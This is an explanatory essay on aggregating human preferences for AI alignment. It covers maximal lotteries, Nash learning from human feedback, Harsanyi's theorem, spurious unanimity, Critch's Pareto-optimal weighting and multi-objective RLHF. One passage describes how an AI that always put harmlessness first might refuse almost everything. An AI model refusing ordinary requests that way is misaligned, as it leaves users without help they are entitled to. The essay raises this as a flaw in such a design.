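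Maximal lotteries are less affected by copies than the Borda count is. Adding a copy of B that every voter ranks just below the original made B the Borda winner, but it leaves the lottery unchanged. Halpern and colleagues warn that this holds only for exact copies. Near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to a whole policy. Developers train a preference model, a network that estimates what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Because it scores pairs, it can represent a cycle. Developers then have two policies compete to produce the answer that people would prefer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. In practice, training also penalises both policies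 for drifting from the starting model. Without that penalty, the equilibrium for a single prompt with a fixed list of answers is the maximal lottery.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.34 when η is 4.6. The trained policy must win at least half its comparisons against every possible opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. It could not do this if its own average utility were less than 1/2.34 of that policy's. The guarantee holds for any starting model, any limit on drift and any way of choosing pairs, as long as people judge every pair often enough. In the example with the joke, Nash learning would choose the brief answer, because people prefer it to the joke.

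The lottery has a good worst case, but it can still do worse than always choosing the same answer. If the 23 voters' utilities equal their Borda points, its expected total utility is 23, compared with 24 for always choosing B and 25 for always choosing C.

### Guarantees for each group

The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population, so a group within it could do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list that developers draw up in advance. Its method gives each user a lottery that depends on which groups they belong to.

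Groups can overlap, since someone may be both young and religious, so developers can't simply run Nash learning separately for each group. Treating every combination of ten groups separately could mean solving 1,024 problems. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one lottery for each group. Whenever a user supplies a comparison, it combines the lotteries of that user's groups and updates them. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is half as large.

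Groups whose members agree lose much less. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the drift limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1, so almost nothing is lost. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

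This method works only if developers know which groups matter and the chatbot has information about who belongs to them. In the earlier example of a college-admissions chatbot, low-income students would get this protection only if the developer listed them as a group and the chatbot had information about the user's income. The method also doesn't help when everyone has to receive the same answer.

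### How common are cycles?

If majorities rarely formed cycles, there would be less reason to give up reward models. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, barring ties, some reward model agrees with every majority exactly when there are no cycles. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes this as happening when the number of annotators grows, but the theorem is about answers.)

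The theorem assumes at least three annotators, who each draw a ranking independently from the Luce model. Every answer i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator ranks an answer first with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. All the weights must lie between two fixed limits, so even a terrible answer keeps some minimum chance of beating an excellent one. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

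These assumptions make the result less damaging to reward models than it sounds. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards ln λᵢ. A reward model could therefore describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear in the majority votes of a limited panel because, among many answers, some have weights λ so close that chance decides which one the panel prefers. If the weights differ, a larger panel judging the same answers would remove most of the cycles. The theorem has little bearing on populations like the 23 voters, where the cycle comes from lasting differences between groups.

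Liu and colleagues estimate that, with three answers, about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. Their estimate treats every mixture as equally likely, which may not be true of real populations. They cite a 2001 paper as evidence that cycles occur in real life, but their own tests are simulations.

Nasipuri and colleagues used real people's rankings from the Habermas Machine, which allow a rough check on how often cycles occur. Their best reward model reversed 1.39% of at most 3,000 preferences, or at most about 42. Every cycle forces at least one reversal, so at most about 42 of the 500 questions, or 8%, had a cycle. The share might be higher with more answers per question or on more divisive topics.

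### What game-based training cannot achieve

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences because it often gives several different answers. They prove that it gives more than one answer exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority. Under the Luce model, an answer that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of answers grows, though only slowly when there are few annotators. With three annotators, having a hundred times as many answers makes such a winner about ten times less likely.

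When a winner does exist, Nash learning without a drift penalty gives that answer every time, even if only 51% of people prefer it. A minority can therefore get its preferred answer only if that answer is part of a cycle, and it may not get it even then. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four answers form a cycle, but the lottery picks three of them with probability one third each and never picks the fourth.

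Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, consider a game that scores each contest between two answers by some function Ψ of the share of people who prefer one to the other, instead of by the share itself. They prove that training still finds an answer that beats all others, if there is one, as long as Ψ scores every losing share below a tie and every winning share at least as high as a tie. To find it, the preference model therefore only needs to predict correctly which answer in each pair the majority prefers.

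When there is no such answer, a natural requirement is to choose only from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside it. For a Ψ that is continuous at one half, this also requires symmetry, so that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is the same for every share t. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this symmetry. Such a model might estimate that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but that only 35% prefer B to A when it sees the pair in the opposite order. A policy trained on it could give answers outside the Smith set.

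They find that matching people's preferences exactly is impossible, for example by giving an answer 60% of the time because 60% of people prefer it. No smooth function Ψ that developers could learn from comparisons guarantees a unique equilibrium with the desired proportions, even if everyone's choices fit a single Bradley-Terry model. With only two answers, a method that always gives the majority's choice cannot also give the other answer 40% of the time.

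### Is it acceptable to answer by lottery?

The maximal lottery's appeal is that no majority would prefer any other way of choosing. It does not promise that individuals will like what they get. For the 23 voters, the chances that a randomly chosen voter receives their favourite or least favourite answer are:

| Method | Favourite | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 39% | 35% |
| Always C | 26% | 17% |
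| Maximal lottery | 37% | 37% |
| One ballot drawn at random | 34% | 35% |

People who mainly want to avoid a bad answer would do best with C, which the lottery almost never picks. The lottery's advantage over always choosing B is also small, because only A beats B, and by a single vote.

A lottery over chatbot answers is also held many times rather than once, so the overall result is almost fixed. If a million people ask the same question, about 636,000 will get B, 273,000 will get A and 91,000 will get C. Chance decides only who gets which answer, regardless of what each person wants. Asking mourners whether they are religious would serve nearly all of them better. Users can also ask again until they get an answer they like, but showing them all three would be more efficient.

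A lottery is easier to justify when a question is controversial, it is unclear what the user wants, and every likely answer is defensible. It is hard to justify when one answer could cause serious harm, because even a 1 in 11 chance of giving that answer would expose tens of thousands of people to it. Developers would need to remove such answers before the lottery, but they could not identify them from comparisons alone.

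## Is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities the right objective, and who sets the weights?

If developers knew how much each person valued each answer, and not just which answers they preferred, the obvious objective would be to add up everyone's utilities, perhaps giving some people more weight than others. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a group must do this if it wants to choose rationally under risk and never override a unanimous preference.

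### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about *lotteries*, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. In expected utility theory, a rational person's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms. One requires that if you prefer x to y, you also prefer a coin flip between x and z to a coin flip between y and z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if they gave each outcome a number, their *von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, and chose the lottery with the highest average utility.

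Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state Harsanyi's theorem with three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- The group respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if some people prefer the first while nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

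There are then positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p, the group's utility is

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later proofs are sound. An example with two people shows the main idea. Suppose the group assigns a utility of 0 to an outcome worth 0 to both people, a₁ to one worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second, and a₂ to one worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both people are indifferent between an outcome worth ½ to each of them and a coin flip between the a₁ and a₂ outcomes, so the group must be indifferent too. The flip is worth ½a₁ + ½a₂ to the group, so the outcome worth ½ to each person must have the same group utility. Other lotteries fix the group's utility for every other outcome in the same way.

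The theorem excludes some attractive objectives. In the earlier example of four replies to a mourner, maximising the lower of the two groups' scores picked the warm neutral reply, worth 5 to religious users and 5 to secular users. A coin flip between the religious reply (9 and 1) and the secular reply (2 and 9) is worth 5.5 and 5 on average. If these scores are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, religious users prefer the flip and secular users are indifferent, so an objective that respects unanimity must rank the flip above the warm reply. But maximising the lower score ranks the warm reply above both the religious and the secular reply, and an objective with that ranking can't put a coin flip between the two above the warm reply without breaking the axioms.

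Small departures from unanimity move a group's utility function only slightly away from a weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the function never violates the unanimity conditions by more than ε, it stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum.

A weighted sum never produces a cycle, and with positive weights it has no dictator. Harsanyi's approach seems to escape Arrow's theorem partly because preferences between lotteries carry cardinal information. In the same example, religious users would be indifferent between the warm reply and a lottery with a 43% chance of the religious reply and a 57% chance of the secular one. For them, the warm reply therefore lies 43% of the way from the worst reply to the best.

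Sen proved that cardinal utilities aren't enough to escape Arrow's impossibility result without comparisons between people. Harsanyi's theorem avoids that result partly because it covers one preference profile at a time, whereas Arrow wanted a single rule that works for every profile. Mongin and Pivato note that the weights can change from profile to profile. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them requires the same comparisons between people that Sen showed to be necessary.

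### The same people, a different winner

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 1.2 leaves that person's preferences unchanged, even between lotteries, but it can change which alternative has the highest total. If the 23 voters' utilities equal their Borda points, C beats B by 25 to 24. If the nine voters who rank B first have their utilities multiplied by 1.2, B beats C by 27.6 to 26.8.

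Giving everyone a weight of 1 is therefore not neutral, because the weights have no meaning until someone has fixed the units of utility. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about Harsanyi's theorem and proposes averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. With equal weights, this amounts to drawing one of the 23 voters' ballots at random. This method requires no common unit, but it ignores how strongly each voter prefers one option to another.

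Harsanyi had his own argument for equal weights. Imagine an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of the group and would take on that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. If the observer obeys expected utility theory, they will rank options by everyone's average utility. (The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know who they would be would protect the worst-off person instead.)

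The observer still has to compare being a religious mourner who receives a secular reply with being a secular mourner who receives a religious one. Harsanyi relied on empathy for this. Mongin and Pivato doubt that empathy is enough, since Alice may be able to imagine having some of Cleopatra's characteristics, but presumably not all of them. Different observers could also make different comparisons and so arrive at different weights, as Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955, and for an AI the observer is in practice whoever builds it.

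### Fixing the scale

One way to avoid relying on anyone's empathy is to rescale utilities by a formula. *Relative utilitarianism*, which Dhillon and Mertens derived from axioms in 1999, gives everyone's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds them up. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that this prevents anyone from outweighing other people by reporting enormous utilities. Another formula gives everyone's utilities the same variance.

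The two formulas can give different results. In this invented example, two equally large groups evaluate four replies. Religious users care only about whether a reply is religious, while secular users also care about its length.

| Reply | Religious users | Secular users | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, brief | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2.53 |
| Religious, long | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.00 |
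| Secular, brief | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.65 |
| Secular, long | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.33 |

Both groups' utilities already run from 0 to 10, so equalising the ranges changes nothing and the brief religious reply wins. But the religious users' utilities are all 0 or 10 and have a standard deviation of 5, compared with 3.77 for the secular users. Dividing each group's utilities by its standard deviation makes the brief secular reply win.

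Each formula also depends on which replies are on the list. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing that equal ranges are sensitive to alternatives that are worse for everyone. Suppose the model also writes a mocking reply, worth −5 to religious users and 0 to secular users. Nobody wants it, but it widens the religious users' range from 10 to 15, so their other preferences count for a third less and the brief secular reply wins. Equal variance is sensitive to copies. If the model writes the brief secular reply twice, the brief religious reply wins by 2.53 to 2.45. If a developer applies either formula to a model's own answers, how much each group counts therefore depends partly on which replies the model tends to write.

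A deeper problem is that both formulas treat everyone as having the same amount at stake, so someone who would be distressed by the wrong reply counts no more than someone who barely minds which reply they get.

Economists have proposed less arbitrary units. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparisons based on the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes a proposal by Fleurbaey and Zuber to rescale utilities so that a little extra income is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) works out when a set of utilities can share a common unit. These proposals make the comparison explicit, but someone still has to defend the choice of unit. Ng's unit, for example, gives more influence to people who notice finer differences in happiness, and it isn't obvious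 that they should have it.

### Is it welfare that the group adds up?

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between risks, which may not reflect how well their lives go. Suppose we could measure well-being directly and found that two cautious people each have a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility equal to the square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first policy produces more total well-being (100 against 72), but a group that adds up utilities with equal weights would choose the second, because it produces more total utility (12 against 10). Harsanyi's theorem is thus compatible with giving priority to the worse off, which utilitarians reject.

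Harsanyi replied that Sen's position amounted to camouflage, because if we choose policies by adding up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, we gain nothing by refusing to call them welfare.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. Greaves argues that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, much as "twice as big" could refer to a cube's sides, faces or volume. Using choices between lotteries to fix the scale was then a reasonable way to make utilitarianism precise. Greaves accepts, however, that the theorem leads only to weighted utilitarianism, because it leaves the weights open. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They think Sen showed only that these utilities might not measure welfare, and that extra axioms could link the two.

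The dispute matters for AI because developers rarely ask annotators to choose between lotteries. RLHF infers the strength of preferences from how consistently people choose, and other methods use ratings. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding up those numbers unless they also predict how people would choose between lotteries.

### Does it matter how a winner is chosen?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the requirement that a group obey expected utility theory. If two people, A and B, have equal claims to one indivisible good, and giving it to A is exactly as good as giving it to B, then the theory implies that flipping a coin is no better than giving it to A. Yet many people would consider the flip fairer, because it gives B a chance.

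*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) discusses two replies that Harsanyi published in 1975. The first is that if a coin flip makes the decision fairer, the same reasoning seems to require another flip after the first, and the group will never decide. The second is that people's talents and circumstances at birth already come from a natural lottery, and Harsanyi saw no reason why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer. Few people would want to reassign everyone's genes at random for the sake of fairness.

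Epstein and Segal answer that the first flip changes the situation. Once A and B have had equal chances and A has won, their claims are no longer equal, so there is no reason to flip again. The same may be true after nature's lottery. Epstein and Segal replace Harsanyi's axiom with weaker conditions that favour coin flips in cases like Diamond's, and prove that welfare must then be a quadratic function of utilities.

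A drawback of this answer is that the group has to take account of the past. In one of Epstein and Segal's examples, a government has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money for two people, and wants to maximise the product of their utilities. Its best plan is to flip a coin for the unit of health and give each person one unit of money. After the flip, this plan would give the winner a utility of 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would change the utilities to 10 and 3, a product of 30, so a government that reapplied the formula would abandon its plan. To keep to the plan, it must change the formula after the flip so that the winner counts for more.

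### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. This is reasonable for coin flips, but people disagree about the likely effects of most policies.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to sweep away the old way of life, and welcome that. The rest want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge. The following numbers are invented, with two equally large groups and a utility of 0 for not building it:

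| | Modernisers | Traditionalists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bridge transforms the country | 80% | 10% |
| Utility if it does | 4 | −8 |
| Utility if it doesn't | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the bridge | 3.4 | 0.1 |

Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge. The two groups' reasons contradict each other, and at least one group must be badly wrong about what will happen. A planner who averaged their beliefs would put the chance of transformation at 45%. The bridge's expected total utility for one moderniser and one traditionalist would then be 0.45 × (−4) + 0.55 × 2 = −0.7, so the planner would reject the bridge even though everyone wants it. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives a shorter example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

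Averaging beliefs in some other way doesn't solve the general problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that when people have different beliefs, respecting both their tastes and their beliefs leads to a dictatorship, as *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts. In Mongin and Pivato's version for two people, the group and both individuals maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities. If the group respects unanimity and the two people agree about at least one pair of options, the two people must have either the same utilities or the same probabilities.

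In the bridge example, unanimity again forces the group to maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. With equal weights, the modernisers' and traditionalists' utilities count in a ratio of 80 to 10 if the bridge transforms the country and 20 to 90 if it doesn't. Changing the weights multiplies both ratios by the same amount, so they remain different as long as the beliefs do. But a group that follows expected utility theory has only one set of utilities for outcomes, so it must combine the modernisers' and traditionalists' utilities in the same ratio whether or not the bridge transforms the country.

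*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* extends the impossibility result to people with vague beliefs. The result holds even if one person's most plausible belief differs only slightly from everyone else's.

Mongin considers respecting unanimity only when people agree about both probabilities and utilities. This avoids the impossibility, but he argues that even shared beliefs can mislead. Suppose an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Anyone who draws white will think the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd, because the other person probably drew black. If both people report "probably odd", an observer can infer that both drew white, which makes the total even. Agreement deserves more weight if people have first told each other what they know, which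 annotators working separately don't do.

### Moving weight to the better forecaster

Mongin gives up unanimity when it is spurious, whereas *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps it and lets the weights depend on what happens. The paper considers two *principals*, such as nations or companies, that share one AI but disagree about the facts. The AI's policy should be Pareto-optimal (on the Pareto front) when each principal judges it by their own beliefs.

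*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each assign a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. A robot will divide the cake after seeing its colour, which doesn't matter to either of them. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour.

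No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30r, sharing it is worth 20, and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 30(1 − r). Alice gets the whole cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, and they share it if r is between those values, whatever the colour. At either threshold, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but Alice or Bob would still expect less than 27.

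Critch's theorem gives the general rule. At each step, a Pareto-optimal AI chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two principals initially assigned to the AI's later observations, given its actions. E₁ and E₂ are each principal's expected utility from the action, under that principal's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

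The proof treats the two principals as one imaginary principal who is unsure which of two worlds is real. In one world, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility matters, and in the other, the same is true of Bob. The starting weights are the odds of the two worlds, and each observation changes those odds by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation favours either world, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

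Small differences in belief can quickly make the weights very unequal. Suppose one principal thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening each day, and the other thinks it has a 40% chance. The first principal's weight relative to the second's is multiplied by 1.5 each day the event happens and divided by 1.5 each day it doesn't. If they start with equal weights and the event happens on 60 of the first 100 days, the first principal ends up with about 3,300 times the weight of the second. The second principal's interests then hardly count, even if the event had nothing to do with those interests.

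### Would people accept it?

Two well-informed parties might sign such an agreement because each expects its own weight to grow. Critch hopes that making shared AI more attractive in this way could help nations avoid an arms race. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must also be willing to honour the agreement after the AI has settled the bets. Once Bob has seen a red cake, he expects nothing from the robot and would do better to break the deal. A nation that had lost most of its influence over a powerful AI would be much more tempted to do the same.

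The bet is also a case of spurious unanimity, since Alice and Bob both prefer it only because each is confident that the other is wrong. Their expected utilities add up to 30 if they bet and 40 if they share, whatever the true chance of a red cake. Mongin's argument implies that the robot has no reason to respect their preference for the bet, but Critch's result shows that if the robot ignores it, both will expect to do worse.

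Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He concedes that this is unrealistic when one of them knows that the other has seen different evidence. They should then exchange information before making a deal, which might remove much of the disagreement. They might also lie about their beliefs to get better terms. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either, since an AI that serves only one principal is also Pareto-optimal. Critch leaves those weights to bargaining, where each side's position depends on what it could get without a deal.

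An AI that serves the public is a harder case because most of its users never agreed to any bet. People with less access to good information would tend to lose influence, although being wrong about the world doesn't make their interests less important. The AI can instead use the best available forecasts and keep everyone's weight fixed. It would then sometimes refuse what everyone asks for, as the planner did with the bridge, and would need to explain which of their beliefs it thinks are mistaken.

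## Can an AI pursue several objectives at once and so avoid fixing the weights?

A developer who doesn't know how much each person or value should count can train an AI on several scores at once and leave the weights until later. This only postpones the decision, because any answer the AI gives will suit some of the scores better than others. Separate scores also let developers guarantee everyone a minimum, or let users set their own balance.

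### Weighted sums and the outcomes they miss

In multi-objective training, each answer y to a prompt x gets a list of rewards, r₁(x, y) to r_M(x, y), with one for each value or group. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number to increase, so developers usually give each objective a weight and train the AI to maximise

w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_M r_M(x, y)

where the weights add up to one. If every weight is positive, the best policy is on the Pareto front, because any policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a higher sum. Training again with other weights can give other points on the front.

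However, some outcomes may not win under any choice of weights. Suppose two people share an AI that can bring about three outcomes, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to them. If the first person has weight w and the second 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third outcome never wins, even though neither of the others is better for both people. Max-min, which maximises the lower of the two utilities, does pick it, because each of the others gives one person 0.

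Yet a coin toss between the first two outcomes gives each person 0.5 on average, more than the 0.4 from the compromise. Max-min therefore selects the toss if we apply it beforehand to each person's average utility, which makes people's chances fair. If we want the results to be fair, we apply it to what people actually end up with after the toss, and it selects the compromise because the toss always leaves someone with 0.

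The difference matters less when the AI decides many times. If the same two people ask a hundred questions and the AI tosses a new coin for each question, each person can expect a total of about 50, compared with 40 from the compromise. The chance that either person gets less than 40 is about 4%. But if the AI decides only once and 0 stands for a serious harm, the loser will take little comfort from having had a fair chance of avoiding it.

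Weighted sums miss the third outcome because it lies in a dent in the front. If it were worth 0.6 to each person, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Randomising fills in such dents by making mixtures of the first two outcomes available, so the third is no longer on the front. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that the same holds for an idealised form of RLHF. If the AI can mix its answers freely and each objective includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, every point on the front maximises some weighted sum. Weighted sums can still miss points if the network is too limited to represent the right mixtures, or if people care about fair results and not just averages.

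### What a weight of 70% means

Even when weights can reach every point on the front, they poorly predict which point a model will reach. Suppose two outcomes score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two objectives, and the starting model produces each half the time. If w is the weight on the first objective and β is the weight of the drift penalty, the trained model produces the first outcome with probability σ((2w − 1)/β). With β = 0.1, setting w to 0.5 gives 50%, 0.6 gives 88% and 0.7 gives 98%. A developer who wanted a 75–25 split would have to set w to 0.555.

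Jiang and colleagues' method estimates how quickly the results move along the front as the weight changes, then picks weights to space the results evenly. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the original. The widest gap between neighbouring results was 2.9 times the narrowest with their method, compared with 5.9 times with evenly spaced weights. However, even spacing depends on the units of the two rewards, so rescaling one would change which weights the method picks.

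*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated fisherman could either fish or gather wood. Agents trained on weighted sums tended to neglect one of the two tasks. We should expect this if the Pareto front is close to a straight line, because even a slight preference for wood then makes it best to gather only wood.

### Five rules, five winners

Developers don't have to use a weighted sum. The utilities below are invented for six replies, all on the Pareto front. A group's shortfall on a reply is the utility it gets from its best reply (14 for group 1 and 7 for group 2) minus the utility it gets from that reply.

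| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Larger shortfall | Product | Lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | **15** | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 24 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 13 | **4** | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 | **32** | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 25 | **5** |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 7 | 1 |

Adding the utilities picks reply 1, which has the highest total but leaves group 2 with almost nothing.

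A threshold rule picks the reply with the highest sum among those that give everyone at least a set minimum. With a minimum of 2, it picks reply 2. It protects people from falling below the minimum but gives no priority to someone just above it.

*Tchebycheff scalarisation* minimises the larger shortfall and picks reply 3. It protects each group from giving up too much compared with its best reply. Developers can also reach points in a dent by weighting the shortfalls differently. But adding one extreme option can change the result. For example, if the AI could also write a reply worth 20 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, group 1's shortfall on every existing reply would grow by 6, and reply 1 would win.

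*Nash welfare* is the product of the utilities, and it is highest for reply 4. A small change raises it when one group's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss, so maximising it protects groups with low utility. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

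Max-min picks reply 5 because it protects whoever is worst off, however much others lose. Moving from reply 4 to reply 5, group 1 loses 3 units and group 2 gains 1. Reply 5 also lies in a dent in the Pareto front, so no weighted sum would choose it.

These rules need different kinds of comparison between people. If we triple all of group 2's utilities, the sum picks reply 6 and max-min picks reply 3, but Nash welfare still picks reply 4 because every product triples. Nash welfare does depend on where each group's zero lies. If we add 6 to all of group 2's original utilities, Nash welfare picks reply 1, while the sum picks reply 1 with or without the addition.

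### Why the front doesn't choose for us

All six replies are on the Pareto front, so the front rules out none of them. The problem tends to get worse with more objectives, because one option is then less likely to beat another on all of them.

Some training methods look for changes that improve every objective at once. They can take a model towards the front, but once it is there, any change makes some objective worse. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier method of this kind may stop at an arbitrary point that doesn't match the user's priorities. In the paper's own method, the user supplies weights. When two objectives conflict, the method shifts the update towards the one that would otherwise do worse, but limits the shift according to those weights. The paper proves that if training settles, it settles at a point where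 no small change would improve the weighted objective.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a negotiation between objectives. Its method partly or wholly ignores an objective's losses when the weighted gains to the others are large, in the hope of reaching a better compromise later. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained this way to be both helpful and harmless, another AI gave its answers an average score of 7.49, against 7.13 for the best alternative. But the formula still contains weights, and nobody negotiates. If the objectives stood for groups of people, the method would let a majority override a minority during training without its agreement.

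Arrow's problem also returns when the "voters" are criteria. Suppose three answers rank P, Q, R on helpfulness, Q, R, P on harmlessness, and R, P, Q on honesty. Majority rule across the criteria then produces a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. Scores alone don't solve this, because a harmlessness score of 2 has no natural relation to a helpfulness score of 2. If we can't compare the scores, Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem applies to criteria as it does to people. A weighted sum avoids the theorem by fixing an exchange rate between the scores, but that rate depends partly on the reward models' scales. Adding ranks instead of scores removes the dependence on scales but brings back the Borda count's sensitivity to which other answers are on the list.

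A dictator in Arrow's sense may be acceptable, though, when it is a criterion rather than a person. An AI that always put harmlessness first would have such a dictator, but this would wrong nobody. However, the slightest gain in harmlessness would outweigh any loss of helpfulness, so the AI might refuse almost everything. A more sensible rule would set a threshold for harmlessness and choose the most helpful answer that meets it. Developers would have to decide what score counts as safe enough, which they can't work out from rankings.

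### The case for keeping rewards separate

*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2018) argued that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require an AI to weigh conflicting considerations, and that maximising a single expected utility is poorly suited to this. Vamplew and colleagues proposed keeping a list of utilities and choosing actions by a non-linear rule, such as one with thresholds. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew and others extended the argument to dispute the view that maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence. They wrote that relying on one number creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

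One could reply that any rule for choosing between lists of scores can be turned back into a single number. Four of the five rules above already reduce the scores to one number, and the threshold rule would too if it used a large enough penalty for falling below the minimum.

This reply fails in the case Diamond raised against Harsanyi. With a single reward for each outcome, a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) can never score higher than both, but an AI that tracks the two people's averages separately can rank the toss higher because it is fairer. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that some reasonable aims can't be expressed as a single reward for each outcome, although Harsanyi would have denied that this one is reasonable.

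Keeping the rewards separate also lets developers see when a model has become more helpful but less safe. They can change the balance later, but they still need a rule for choosing it.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply max-min to groups of language model users. It begins with an impossibility result, which shows that when groups have different preferences, a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of what is best for some group by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences diverge from other people's and as its share of the data shrinks.

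The theorem shows that one reward can't match several different sets of preferences at once, but it leaves open whether some compromise would be acceptable to all the groups. Max-min also produces a single policy, which can't be every group's favourite.

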